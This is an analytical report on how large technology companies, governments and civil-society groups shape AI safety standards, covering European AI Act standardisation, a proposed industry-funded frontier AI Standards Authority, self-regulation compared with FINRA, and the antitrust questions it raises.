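The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is a useful test of influence because large companies had many advantages and still did not get what they wanted. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the standard's editor worked for Microsoft and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. An expert on both committees described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use the standard for the AI Act, but JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead.

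The European Commission had the best-documented effect of any participant on this outcome, but a measure based on votes would give it no influence because it had no vote. The Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17. Seven of its officials are registered with JTC 21 as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the Act. The officials do not write the drafts, but everyone on the committee knows that the Commission can refuse to cite the finished standards. JTC 21's own experts had similar objections to ISO/IEC 42001, so the committee might have rejected it anyway.

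Companies may have had a clearer success in getting SC 42 to adopt recommendations instead of requirements. The expert on both committees said that requirements cost industry a lot of money and that, because of lobbying by technology companies, ISO/IEC standards often contain only recommendations. This is plausible, but another explanation is that SC 42's member countries have different laws and can all accept a recommendation more easily. The best evidence for the expert's claim would be a series of drafts in which "shall" became "should" after a company's comment.

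The definition of risk shows how easily a text that suits companies can be mistaken for evidence of their influence. ISO's definition suits them, and according to the same expert, nobody in SC 42 challenged it until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law. But SC 42 inherited the definition from ISO's general standard on risk management, so companies did not have to change anything to get it. They may have prevented a change, but only if someone proposed one.

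Researchers can also compare the texts of standards. Using a progress chart published by JTC 21's chair, Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards the committee was developing had high or very high similarity to ISO/IEC texts. Together with the figures on editors, this suggests a route by which an American company's wording could reach European law. It does not show that the wording was controversial or that anyone else would have written it differently.

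Companies also pay for some of the committee's meetings. Microsoft and Ireland's standards body hosted the JTC 21 plenary at Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the Turin plenary that November. The Commission said that the national standards body chooses the venue and that the meeting after Dublin took place at a university. Hosting probably helps a company meet people and look public-spirited, but nobody has linked either meeting to a change in a standard.

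There is good evidence that large technology companies have more opportunities than other participants to influence AI standards. Evidence that a particular company changed a particular clause is much rarer, largely because the records that could provide it are closed.

### The case for company participation

The European Commission calls industry's large role a "functional feature" of technical standards. Companies build the systems, know which tests are practical and will have to apply the standards, so a committee without them would probably write worse ones. But expertise does not fully explain who takes part, since several developers of the most capable models are largely absent. It also does not explain why one company needs to speak through several national delegations.

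Some of the questions are not technical. Under the Act, the risk that remains after a provider takes precautions must be "acceptable", and the standards are supposed to help providers work out what that means. Researchers Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, observed that the EU had never before used harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. Engineers can measure how often a hiring system rejects women, but their training does not prepare them to decide how large a gap between women's and men's rejection rates the law should tolerate.

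Countries also answer this question differently. The American "four-fifths rule" treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as possible evidence of discrimination. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants, for example, a rate below 40% for women would raise suspicion. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said it would be illegal in Britain to use a standard based on this rule. A British lawyer or equality body could contribute more here than another software engineer.

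Another defence is that delegates have to follow their country's agreed position. A Microsoft employee who leads a delegation may not vote for what Microsoft wants instead, and Corporate Europe Observatory gives no example of anyone who broke this rule. The rule guards against a single delegate, but less well against a company that helped write the national position. It also does not cover the working groups, where experts speak for themselves and most of the drafting happens.

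Even a loyal delegate has some freedom. An anonymous JTC 21 expert told the campaigners, "You can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object," and also mentioned the well-timed clarification question. A trade-union delegate could learn these ordinary negotiating skills too, but people who attend every meeting for years have more chances to practise them.

The Commission also argues that civil society is better represented in JTC 21 than in other product-safety work, naming groups such as the children's rights organisation 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. This is probably true. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees called AI the most diverse standards process they had been involved in. Non-governmental organisations also made up 9% of the JTC 21 sample, while a 2004 study put their share in ISO's work at 3%. The comparison is rough because the study is old and covers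 a different organisation. The Commission gave no figures for other European committees.

Civil society could have a larger share in AI standards committees than in other product-safety committees and still have too little for the subject. A committee that writes standards for hiring software needs more experts on discrimination than one that works on the flammability of toys.

### Remedies and their results

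Since 2012, EU rules have given four organisations a right to take part in European standards work. They represent consumers (ANEC), workers (ETUC), the environment (ECOS) and small businesses (Small Business Standards). On average, the EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year, ETUC €366,000, ECOS €833,000 and Small Business Standards €1.65 million, or roughly €4.2 million in total. The money covers all their standards work, not just AI. According to the European Commission, the grants offset most of the organisations' costs, but the organisations still find international standards hard to influence and the long procedures expensive.

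The funding has clearly enabled civil-society groups to participate. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that ETUC attended the November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen. ECOS seems mainly to monitor the AI work. Civil-society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights, but this is their own assessment.

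ANEC's early work on EN 18286 and the draft's annex on affected persons are some evidence of consumer influence. But the AI Act's definition of risk already gave JTC 21 a reason to address affected persons, and the Commission had insisted on that definition. JTC 21 might have written the annex without ANEC, so the case does not prove consumer influence, just as a clause that suits Microsoft does not prove that Microsoft influenced the standard.

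None of the four organisations can vote on a standard. Votes would make them harder to ignore, but a vote comes late and applies to the whole text. Changing a clause usually requires being in the working group while its members are still arguing about it, which the organisations can already do if they have the staff. More money for staff might therefore help them more than a few votes would. It would not help them much in SC 42, because their European status does not give them an automatic place in ISO or the IEC.

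The American standards agency NIST has tried to involve outsiders earlier through "zero drafts", preliminary texts that a wide range of people can help shape before a formal committee begins work. Britain's AI Standards Hub has run a similar pilot. These schemes address the advantage of whoever supplies the first draft, and they let people contribute without learning the committee's procedures. Some civil-society experts told Roberts and Ziosi that people would not gain meaningful influence without full participation. They have a point, because a committee can rewrite a zero draft after the public contributors are no longer involved. Comparing each draft with the published standard would show how often this happens.

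Broader participation can also cause delays. Roberts and Ziosi heard that new members who could not attend regularly sometimes reopened questions the committee had nearly settled. When the committee is already late, this can lead to emergency measures such as the small drafting team, which give outsiders even less say. Steady funding for a few people may work better than occasional invitations to many.

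Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' employers, the consultants' clients, and the committees' minutes and working documents, and to improve the balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, which put 13 questions to the Commission. She noted that the Commission's claim not to be responsible for the standard-setting process seemed hard to reconcile with recent court rulings. The EU's Court of Justice had held in 2016 that the Commission must monitor the standards bodies' work in detail. In 2024 it held that finished harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest requires access to them.

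The Commission answered that a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the 2024 ruling did not cover drafts or minutes. It also argued that disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. This concern is reasonable for drafts, because CEN and CENELEC's members sell the finished standards. Nobody buys a list of employers, so the argument is less convincing there.

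The Commission had also told the campaigners that the department responsible for AI did not receive minutes directly or hold documents showing where the experts worked. But it said elsewhere that the committee uploads its minutes to a shared platform that five officials from the AI Office unit involved can access. That platform links each expert only to the national body that appointed them. If the Commission does not know the experts' employers, it will find it hard to tell when experts appointed by different countries work for the same company.

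The complainants also wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission refused because those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that sells AI systems. That is a good reason not to copy the rules in full, but it doesn't rule out asking people to name their employers, which would exclude no one.

By April 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho accepted that the Commission had explained its monitoring and inclusiveness efforts, but she still wanted to know whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness. She also noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also justify releasing minutes and lists of participants. The European Ombudsman's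 *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) gave the outcome on 27 November. The Ombudsman sided with the complainants at least on the need for more transparency, but she cannot force the Commission to act.

A list of the experts' employers would settle the argument over head counts and show when one company's employees represent several countries. The experts' comments on each draft, together with the committee's responses, would come much closer to measuring influence, because researchers could see who asked for a change, who objected and what the next draft contained. They would still miss private conversations, and making minutes public might lead members to do more of their bargaining in private.

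A regulation that the Commission proposed on 6 October 2026 may change the rules for every European standards committee. It would increase transparency, help smaller firms take part and cut the average time needed for a standard from about six years to four, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). It would also make certain standards cited in EU law free to read. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) describes the proposal as repealing the 2012 regulation, which guarantees the four societal organisations their role. The European Parliament and the Council must still consider the proposal and decide how much time a faster procedure leaves for people who are not paid to attend.

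## Why developers choose one forum over another

By late 2026, a company that wanted to influence how developers test AI models had many forums to choose from. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* lists a Japanese-led G7 project, the EU AI Act, US government evaluations and a United Nations panel with its own principles, and calls the result a "cacophony". Another initiative followed on 4 December, when executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, launched the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace. The industry had helped to write them. Under the principles, developers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but their backers do not intend them to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

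Forum shopping means choosing the rule-making body most likely to produce the rule one wants. Microsoft's decision to take Office Open XML through Ecma, where it could start from its own text, is a fairly clear example. But a company may also prefer a body because it works faster or has better experts, so the choice alone is weak evidence of forum shopping. The evidence is stronger if the company avoided a suitable body because it expected a stricter rule there.

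Companies that write rules for their industry exercise private authority, which is the ability of non-state actors to make rules that others follow. A government may delegate this authority, as the United States has done for stockbrokers. Otherwise companies have to persuade rivals and customers to accept their rules, as frontier developers have had to do so far.

### Consortia, standards bodies and self-regulators

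| | Who writes the rules | Who votes | Who enforces them | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium, such as the Frontier Model Forum | Members' staff | Members, or a board they choose | Usually nobody | Any member |
| Standards body, such as ISO | Experts in working groups | National bodies | Nobody, unless a law or contract refers to the standard | Any company, but the standard may still affect it |
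| Self-regulator, such as FINRA, which oversees US brokers | Its own staff, with advice from the industry | Its board, subject to a public regulator's approval | The self-regulator, through fines and bans | Only a company that gives up the regulated business |

The three differ most in what happens to a company that leaves. If Microsoft resigned from every ISO working group, its customers could still demand ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. It could leave the Frontier Model Forum and ignore the Forum's reports without breaking any rule.

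### What a frontier developer gains from a consortium

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis suggests updating safety tests about every quarter. On that schedule, a test could change 12 times in the 36 months an ISO project may take to reach the approval stage. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, said that the time between model generations is now "measured in weeks", according to the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). A standard on assigning responsibility within a company can stay useful through several generations of models, but a fixed set of test questions probably can't, because models soon answer them all correctly or see them in training.

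A consortium also gives its members more control. A developer's proposal in SC 42 has to satisfy national bodies from dozens of countries, including China, while a proposal in the Frontier Model Forum mostly has to satisfy other companies with similar products and legal worries. A small group can also discuss tests in private, and developers have a good reason to do so for some of them. Publishing a detailed test of whether a model helps make a biological weapon, for example, might help someone make one.

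Standards from formal bodies carry more legal weight under world trade rules and the EU AI Act. California's SB 53 is more favourable to consortia because it requires large developers to explain how their frameworks take account of "industry-consensus best practices" as well as national and international standards. A Forum report could plausibly count as evidence of such practices, so members have a reason to write one even if no standards body adopts it.

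Consortia struggle most with credibility because their members write rules for themselves, and outsiders may suspect that the companies left out whatever they found expensive. ISO can partly answer this criticism because national bodies vote on its standards.

These differences help explain why Microsoft works in both kinds of forum while OpenAI has been largely absent from the committees. Microsoft sells cloud services to governments and regulated businesses in many countries, so a standard that all of them recognise is worth several years of work. A developer that mainly wants an agreed method for testing its next model would get a committee's standard too late. But companies rarely explain these choices in public, and OpenAI may simply have had no standards department.

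### What the forums have produced on evaluation

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum's four founders in 2024. In 2025, the members agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum's technical reports describe how members test for dangerous capabilities, set thresholds and use outside assessors. The reports mostly describe common practice and do not set a score that a model must reach before release. The Forum cannot stop a member from ignoring them.

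MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, is closer to an ordinary product test. It sends a chatbot more than 24,000 prompts in twelve categories of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. MLCommons keeps some prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. The benchmark compares the chatbot's share of unsafe answers with that of reference models and gives one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent". A grade of "Good" therefore means that the chatbot is roughly as safe as the reference models, which may not be safe enough for a given use.

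AILuminate also measures something different from the tests in safety frameworks. It checks whether a chatbot gives unsafe answers to dangerous or sensitive requests, while a framework's tests measure what a model could do for a skilled and determined user if its safeguards failed. A model could therefore earn a high grade from MLCommons and still exceed a developer's threshold for cyberattack capability.

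Frontier developers have also turned to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. In December 2025, it set up the Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, and OpenAI contributed a format for giving instructions to coding agents. Both are coordination standards, so developers gain by adopting them. An engineer can test whether a tool follows the protocol, but that test does not show whether an agent will misuse the tool.

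SC 42 has begun work on ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for benchmarking language models and for red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026) names Gealy, of the non-profit SaferAI, as the standard's editor. He also edits a preliminary SC 42 project on AI model safety and co-edits JTC 21's standard on risk management. Developers that avoid SC 42 therefore leave some of the drafting to SaferAI, which wants stricter rules.

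*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) systematically compares developers' frameworks with international standards on risk management and identifies where they agree and diverge. Britain's AI Security Institute is trying another way to connect the two. It plans to develop voluntary best practice with companies and says the results could later inform formal standards (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). If this works, developers could settle a method quickly in a small group and bring it to ISO once it had stopped changing.

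### From Hassabis's proposal to the Standards Authority

Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair, published his framework on 14 July 2026. A month earlier, the US government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. For the developers, the realistic alternative to a new body was therefore unpredictable government control.

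Hassabis wanted the United States to establish a standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by the industry. The body would set benchmarks for deciding which models count as "frontier". Developers of those models would voluntarily submit them up to 30 days before release for tests of cyber, biological and other serious risks. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States.

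The body would at first design its tests with the developers, but later build its own and keep them secret. It could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis told Axios that most of the board would be independent and that he hoped to have the body running by the end of the year.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI reacted favourably. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* pointed out that xAI's support was notable because it was the only major frontier developer outside the Frontier Model Forum. Hassabis wanted the rules to cover models from every country, but TechCentral noted that he did not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit theirs. Access to the American market would give the body some power over them, but less over an open model that anyone can download abroad.

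Amodei preferred a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models. Hassabis's plan would give the companies more influence, because they would pay for the body and have seats on its board instead of having to lobby an agency from outside.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint standards body before Amodei called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the idea came from Hassabis's proposal.

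By then the companies were losing hope of federal oversight. A draft executive order to create a public-private body had stalled for lack of support inside the administration, after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation. The White House told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before it did more. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead with their group without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the group's tentative name and says that nobody had set out its enforcement powers.

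The fullest public account of the plan is a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. It gives the Authority four main tasks:

- support testing by third parties before a model's release
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises
- certify outside auditors

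The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's AI centre already does some of this work, but some members of the group thought it had too few resources. The group had not settled membership either. It did not expect Meta and many open-source developers to be in the first round of evaluations, though they could come under the standards if their models became capable enough.

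Possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, was a candidate for scientific adviser. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list.

None of the three companies appears to have announced a launch by early December, but they and three others had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside assessment. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes a White House statement on a follow-up meeting on 3 December. The companies promised to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They may therefore choose their auditors before the Authority exists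 to certify any.

The developers first sought a body with federal oversight and moved to a private one when the administration would not provide that oversight, so this history does not fit simple forum shopping. Their interests still shaped the plan, since they chose to write the standards themselves instead of taking them to a body where others could vote.

### How the plan differs from FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body funded by fees and other charges on the brokerage industry, but its power comes from law. The Securities Exchange Act requires most brokers that deal with the public to belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can change them. Brokers can also appeal FINRA penalties to the SEC.

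| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Standards Authority, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public supervision | SEC, under statute | Federal oversight | None |
| Membership or testing | Compulsory for most brokers that deal with the public | Voluntary at first, later a condition of release in the US | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and expulsion | No US release for a model that fails, once tests are compulsory | Not set out |

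The planned Authority would therefore copy FINRA's funding model and closeness to the industry, but would lack the features that make FINRA hard to ignore. As reported, it is closer to a consortium with an audit programme. It could still be useful, especially if it gives outsiders better information about how companies test their models.

### When a firm would test

A variant of the earlier two-firm example shows why penalties and the right to leave matter. Here, a firm that skips the safety test while its rival runs it also gets to market first and takes some of the rival's customers. If both skip it, neither gains an advantage and both suffer from the resulting accidents. The table gives illustrative results for one firm, and its rival faces the same figures.

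| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | −2 | −5 |
| Firm skips | +3 | −4 |

If the rival tests, the firm gains 5 by skipping, because it gets +3 instead of −2. If the rival skips, the firm gains 1 by also skipping, because it gets −4 instead of −5. Both firms therefore skip, as before, and each gets −4 instead of the −2 it would get if both tested.

Suppose a self-regulator fines any firm that skips testing. A fine below 1 doesn't change either firm's choice. With a fine between 1 and 5, a firm does better to test if its rival skips, but to skip if its rival tests. For example, with a fine of 3, a firm whose rival tests gets 0 by skipping and −2 by testing. One firm then tests and gets −5 while the other skips, so a weak rule can leave the careful firm bearing the burden of everyone's safety. Both firms test only if the fine is more than 5.

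Even a large fine won't deter a firm from skipping the test if it can leave with little loss. Suppose the Authority fines a firm 20 for skipping, but a firm that resigns first loses only 2 in reputation. By resigning and skipping the test, it ends up with 3 − 2 = 1, which is better than the −2 from staying and testing. The effective penalty is the smaller of the fine and the loss from leaving, so the loss from leaving also has to exceed 5. FINRA can rely on fines because a broker that leaves usually has to stop dealing with the public. Hassabis's proposal would have had a similar effect once a model needed to pass the tests before its release in the United States.

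A private body could make leaving more expensive if large customers or insurers insisted on membership. It might also work without fines, because the same companies release models repeatedly. If a firm skips testing once, it gains 5. If its rival responds by never testing again, the firm gets −4 instead of −2 on every later release, so after three releases it has lost more than it gained. This threat works only if the rival finds out that the firm skipped, which an auditor could help with. It works less well if the firms believe the next model could decide who wins the market.

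### The case for self-regulation and the objections

Developers have knowledge that most governments lack, and they can pay for large-scale testing. Hassabis argues that such testing needs highly paid specialists and a great deal of computing power, and that the industry should supply most of the money. A private body can also start work before a legislature has agreed on anything, which is a serious advantage in the United States, where the administration has resisted new regulation. The Accord acknowledges that its steps may later become law, and lawmakers would then be able to work from rules that companies had already tried.

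Robinson told the Los Angeles Times that self-policing is "no substitute for hard law" and leaves companies a lot of freedom. The game supports his view on penalties, though a weak body may still be better than none while there is no law. The greater danger is that the body makes a law seem unnecessary. 李 reports that someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum had a related doubt, that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem.

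Smaller competitors object that their larger rivals would write the rules. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Both he and the companies he criticises have a commercial interest in the dispute. A $10 million test takes 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $1 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million.

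Hassabis's proposal would exempt models below the frontier, which removes much of this objection for start-ups. The objection is stronger for a company about to reach the frontier, because its established competitors would have helped decide where the frontier begins and what a newcomer must do there. A majority-independent board would reduce the problem, but it is unclear whether the planned Authority would have one.

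### Whether the firms need an antitrust exemption

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Telling a rival about a security flaw is usually safe, and agreeing on a common test is often defensible. Agreeing to release models more slowly is much riskier because the companies stop competing on something customers care about. Hassabis's standards body could have coordinated such a slowdown.

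Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the three companies did not need a waiver to discuss safety. The two men may have meant different conversations, since Amodei was also proposing that companies slow down. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that several experts thought existing law already allowed coordination against catastrophic risks.

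Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce antitrust law, was more hostile. He said that when companies ask for both regulations and an antitrust exemption, "all of my alarm bells go off". In his view, the regulations would keep out new competitors and the exemption would further protect established companies. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

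This concern has precedent. In the 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit faced competition from plastic. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the main electrical safety code and vote against a proposal to allow plastic conduit, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies argued that plastic was a fire hazard. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a company in this position was not immune from an antitrust suit, even though many governments routinely wrote the code into law.

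Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a proposed agreement. Another warned against weighing safety benefits against harm to competition, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. In that case, an engineers' professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work, and the Court rejected the defence. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the experts or say how many answered, but its summary is probably a fair guide to the range of opinion.

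The companies have gone ahead without a formal antitrust exemption. Under the Accord, signatories will meet regularly to set safety standards, and *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, suggests that this could serve as the waiver Amodei wanted. The Accord might discourage federal agencies from suing, but a presidential document does not change antitrust law or bind private plaintiffs. The same newsletter reports that a lawsuit has already accused Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

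The SEC's supervision of FINRA also helps protect it from antitrust suits. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had made its members cut their direct wire connections to a Texas dealer without giving him a hearing. The Supreme Court allowed his antitrust suit, partly because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. In 1975, the Court protected the exchange's fixed commissions from a similar suit because the SEC had power over them.

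The Standards Authority would have trouble with this distinction. To make every developer test, it needs a penalty large enough to hurt a company that refuses. But if competitors jointly impose such a penalty without public supervision, a court may treat it as an illegal boycott. A statute could give the body both stronger penalties and better legal protection, but it would also let a public agency overrule the companies. Ferguson will have some say in whether the administration asks for such a statute. The Standard's *Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar, to head task force* lists him among the leaders of a federal task force that has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play in AI. If the 120 days run from the task force's announcement on 4 October, its report is due at the start of February 2027, just after the companies' deadline for their own internal standards.

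## Whether firms lead their home governments or follow them

The leading American developers planned a private standards body only after their government declined to oversee one. A company's choice of forum therefore seems to depend partly on what its home government will allow, but this example doesn't show whether firms or governments usually prevail. Political scientists have given at least three answers to that question, and each leads to a different expectation about AI standards.

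### Three theories of who decides

Daniel Drezner argues in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that the governments of the largest economies decide which global rules work. A large home market gives a government little reason to change its rules and gives smaller countries a reason to copy them. Suppose changing its rules costs a country 5% of its industrial output and saves its exporters 10% of their sales to the market whose rules it adopts. A small country that produces 100 and sells 80 of it to a large market would pay 5 to save 8, so it changes its rules. If two large markets each produce 1,000 and each sells 200 to the other, each would pay 50 to save 20, so neither changes.

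In Drezner's theory, great powers that agree on a rule can make it work even if others object, for instance by moving it to a small club of like-minded states. When they disagree, they promote rival standards or sign a "sham" standard that nobody enforces. Companies matter in this theory mainly at home, where they press their government to avoid costly changes. Drezner counted the United States and the EU as the great powers in 2007, and China now plausibly belongs with them. The theory predicts that no safety standard will bind AI developers worldwide unless these powers support it, whatever the developers want.

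Büthe and Mattli pay more attention to the private committees in their 2011 book *The New Global Rulers*. They argue that a company does well there if it learns of proposals early through its national standards system and that system then represents it with a single position. European countries mostly have a single national standards body, which fits the way ISO and the IEC work. The United States has many competing bodies, and their surveys found American companies at a disadvantage. In accounting, where the United States has one dominant standard-setter, American companies had the advantage. For AI, the theory predicts that European companies will do better than American ones in SC 42.

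Ian Bremmer's *The Technopolar Moment* (2021) claims that the largest technology companies have a kind of sovereignty over the digital world because they design and control it. If he is right, we would expect governments to mostly adopt what these companies have written, and the companies to often prevail when their own government objects.

All three theories predict success for a company whose government wants the same thing. The useful cases are those in which the two disagree.

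### American companies and their government

American standard-setting is largely private. ANSI, a non-profit federation, represents the country in ISO, and a 1995 law requires federal agencies, where practical, to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own. NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement agency, supplies scientists and coordinates federal participation, but it doesn't regulate companies.

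The Biden administration created an AI safety institute inside NIST in 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and helps industry write voluntary standards. The administration also told it to guard against foreign rules that burden American companies and to work for American dominance of international AI standards. Current policy therefore supports standards bodies as a way for American companies to gain an advantage, but opposes using them as a step towards global regulation.

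Büthe and Mattli's prediction fits the older multinationals poorly. Microsoft and IBM have supplied editors for ISO/IEC texts, and one company's staff represented seven countries in Europe. If a transnational firm's home standards system fits poorly with the international bodies, the firm can make up for this by joining better-fitting systems abroad through its subsidiaries. The prediction fits OpenAI and Anthropic better, since neither is on the American committee, but their lack of interest in a slow standards process explains their absence at least as well.

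A better test of who leads came in May 2019, when the US Commerce Department put Huawei on a list of companies that Americans need a licence to supply with certain technology. American companies were unsure whether they could legally discuss designs in meetings that Huawei attended, and some held back from standards work. Industry complained that this ceded standards work to Huawei. In June 2020, the department allowed such disclosures for standards development without a licence, and it widened the exemption in 2022.

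The government had weakened its own companies in private committees, apparently without meaning to. The companies got the first exemption after about 13 months by arguing that the rule harmed the national interest. This fits Drezner's theory well, because the companies had to persuade their government before they could safely return to the committees.

### China and Huawei's posts in SC 42

China's participation is more centralised. A government agency, the Standardization Administration of China, holds the country's seat in ISO, and an institute under the industry ministry organises much of the AI work. Official guidelines from 2024 called for more than 50 new national and industry AI standards by 2026 and participation in more than 20 international ones. Company experts still do much of the drafting, as they do elsewhere.

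A government can quickly give force to a domestic standard. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes a Chinese draft with specific tests that a generative model must pass before its provider can register it. No SC 42 document has had a comparable effect on a model's release.

The posts that Huawei employees held in SC 42 in January 2025, including the chair, have attracted suspicion for this reason. They show that Huawei pays for standards work and that other members were willing to let its employees run meetings. The chair also has some power through its discretion over consensus.

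But the posts are poor evidence that Beijing directs SC 42. Under ISO and IEC rules, a subcommittee's secretariat nominates its chair. ANSI, the American standards body, runs SC 42's secretariat, so the Huawei executive became chair through an American nomination. He must act neutrally and has no vote. A series of disputed rulings on consensus that favoured the Chinese position would be convincing evidence, but nobody has published one.

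Chinese companies do not always side with one another either. In 2016, the members of 3GPP, a mobile-telephone consortium in which companies vote for themselves, chose error-correcting codes for 5G. In an early round Lenovo backed a code that Qualcomm favoured, and in a later round it backed Huawei's. When Chinese internet users discovered this in 2018, they accused Lenovo of disloyalty, and its founder publicly defended its patriotism. Lenovo had apparently voted on commercial grounds, but a Chinese company that remembers the episode may be more careful about voting against another. In SC 42, such a company would also have to persuade China's national body to support its position.

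Washington's distrust has some basis. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* cites a Carnegie Endowment essay that found the Chinese government had a record of trying to manipulate international organisations and used its Belt and Road investment programme to promote favourable standards. But this evidence is about state policy, and Huawei may want the same standards as Beijing for its own commercial reasons.

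### The European Union's power to refuse

The EU requests standards from private bodies but can refuse the result. The Commission's refusal of ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 is the clearest case of a public authority overruling large companies on AI standards. Article 41 of the AI Act also lets the Commission replace a missing or inadequate standard with "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity.

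It can also change who takes part. ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body, lets companies vote directly. In its 2022 standardisation strategy, the Commission complained that some multinationals had more votes there than the bodies representing everyone else. An amendment that year gave national standards bodies control over decisions on standards the Commission requests, and the Commission left ETSI out of its request for AI standards.

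But the Commission depends on the drafters' timetable. If it refuses a draft, it always waits months for another, and a company that wants the law to start later loses nothing from the delay. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. The EU later postponed the duties for uses such as hiring by 16 months, partly because the standards weren't ready. The companies may have influenced this decision, but the US government was also pressing for looser rules, and the late standards were a problem regardless of the companies' complaints.

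Drezner's theory explains why the Commission can reject a draft standard, since most companies will go to considerable trouble for access to the European market. It explains the content of the standards less well, because officials who reject a draft still need someone to write a better one, and many of the people who can write one work for the companies.

### What safety institutes could add

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes* argues that SC 42's national members mostly lack deep expertise in AI and rely on domestic stakeholders, which makes capture by industry more likely. Government safety institutes could reduce this dependence because they have technical staff but no product to sell, and they already work with one another. An institute can't take over a country's seat in ISO, but it can advise the national body or have one of its experts nominated to a working group.

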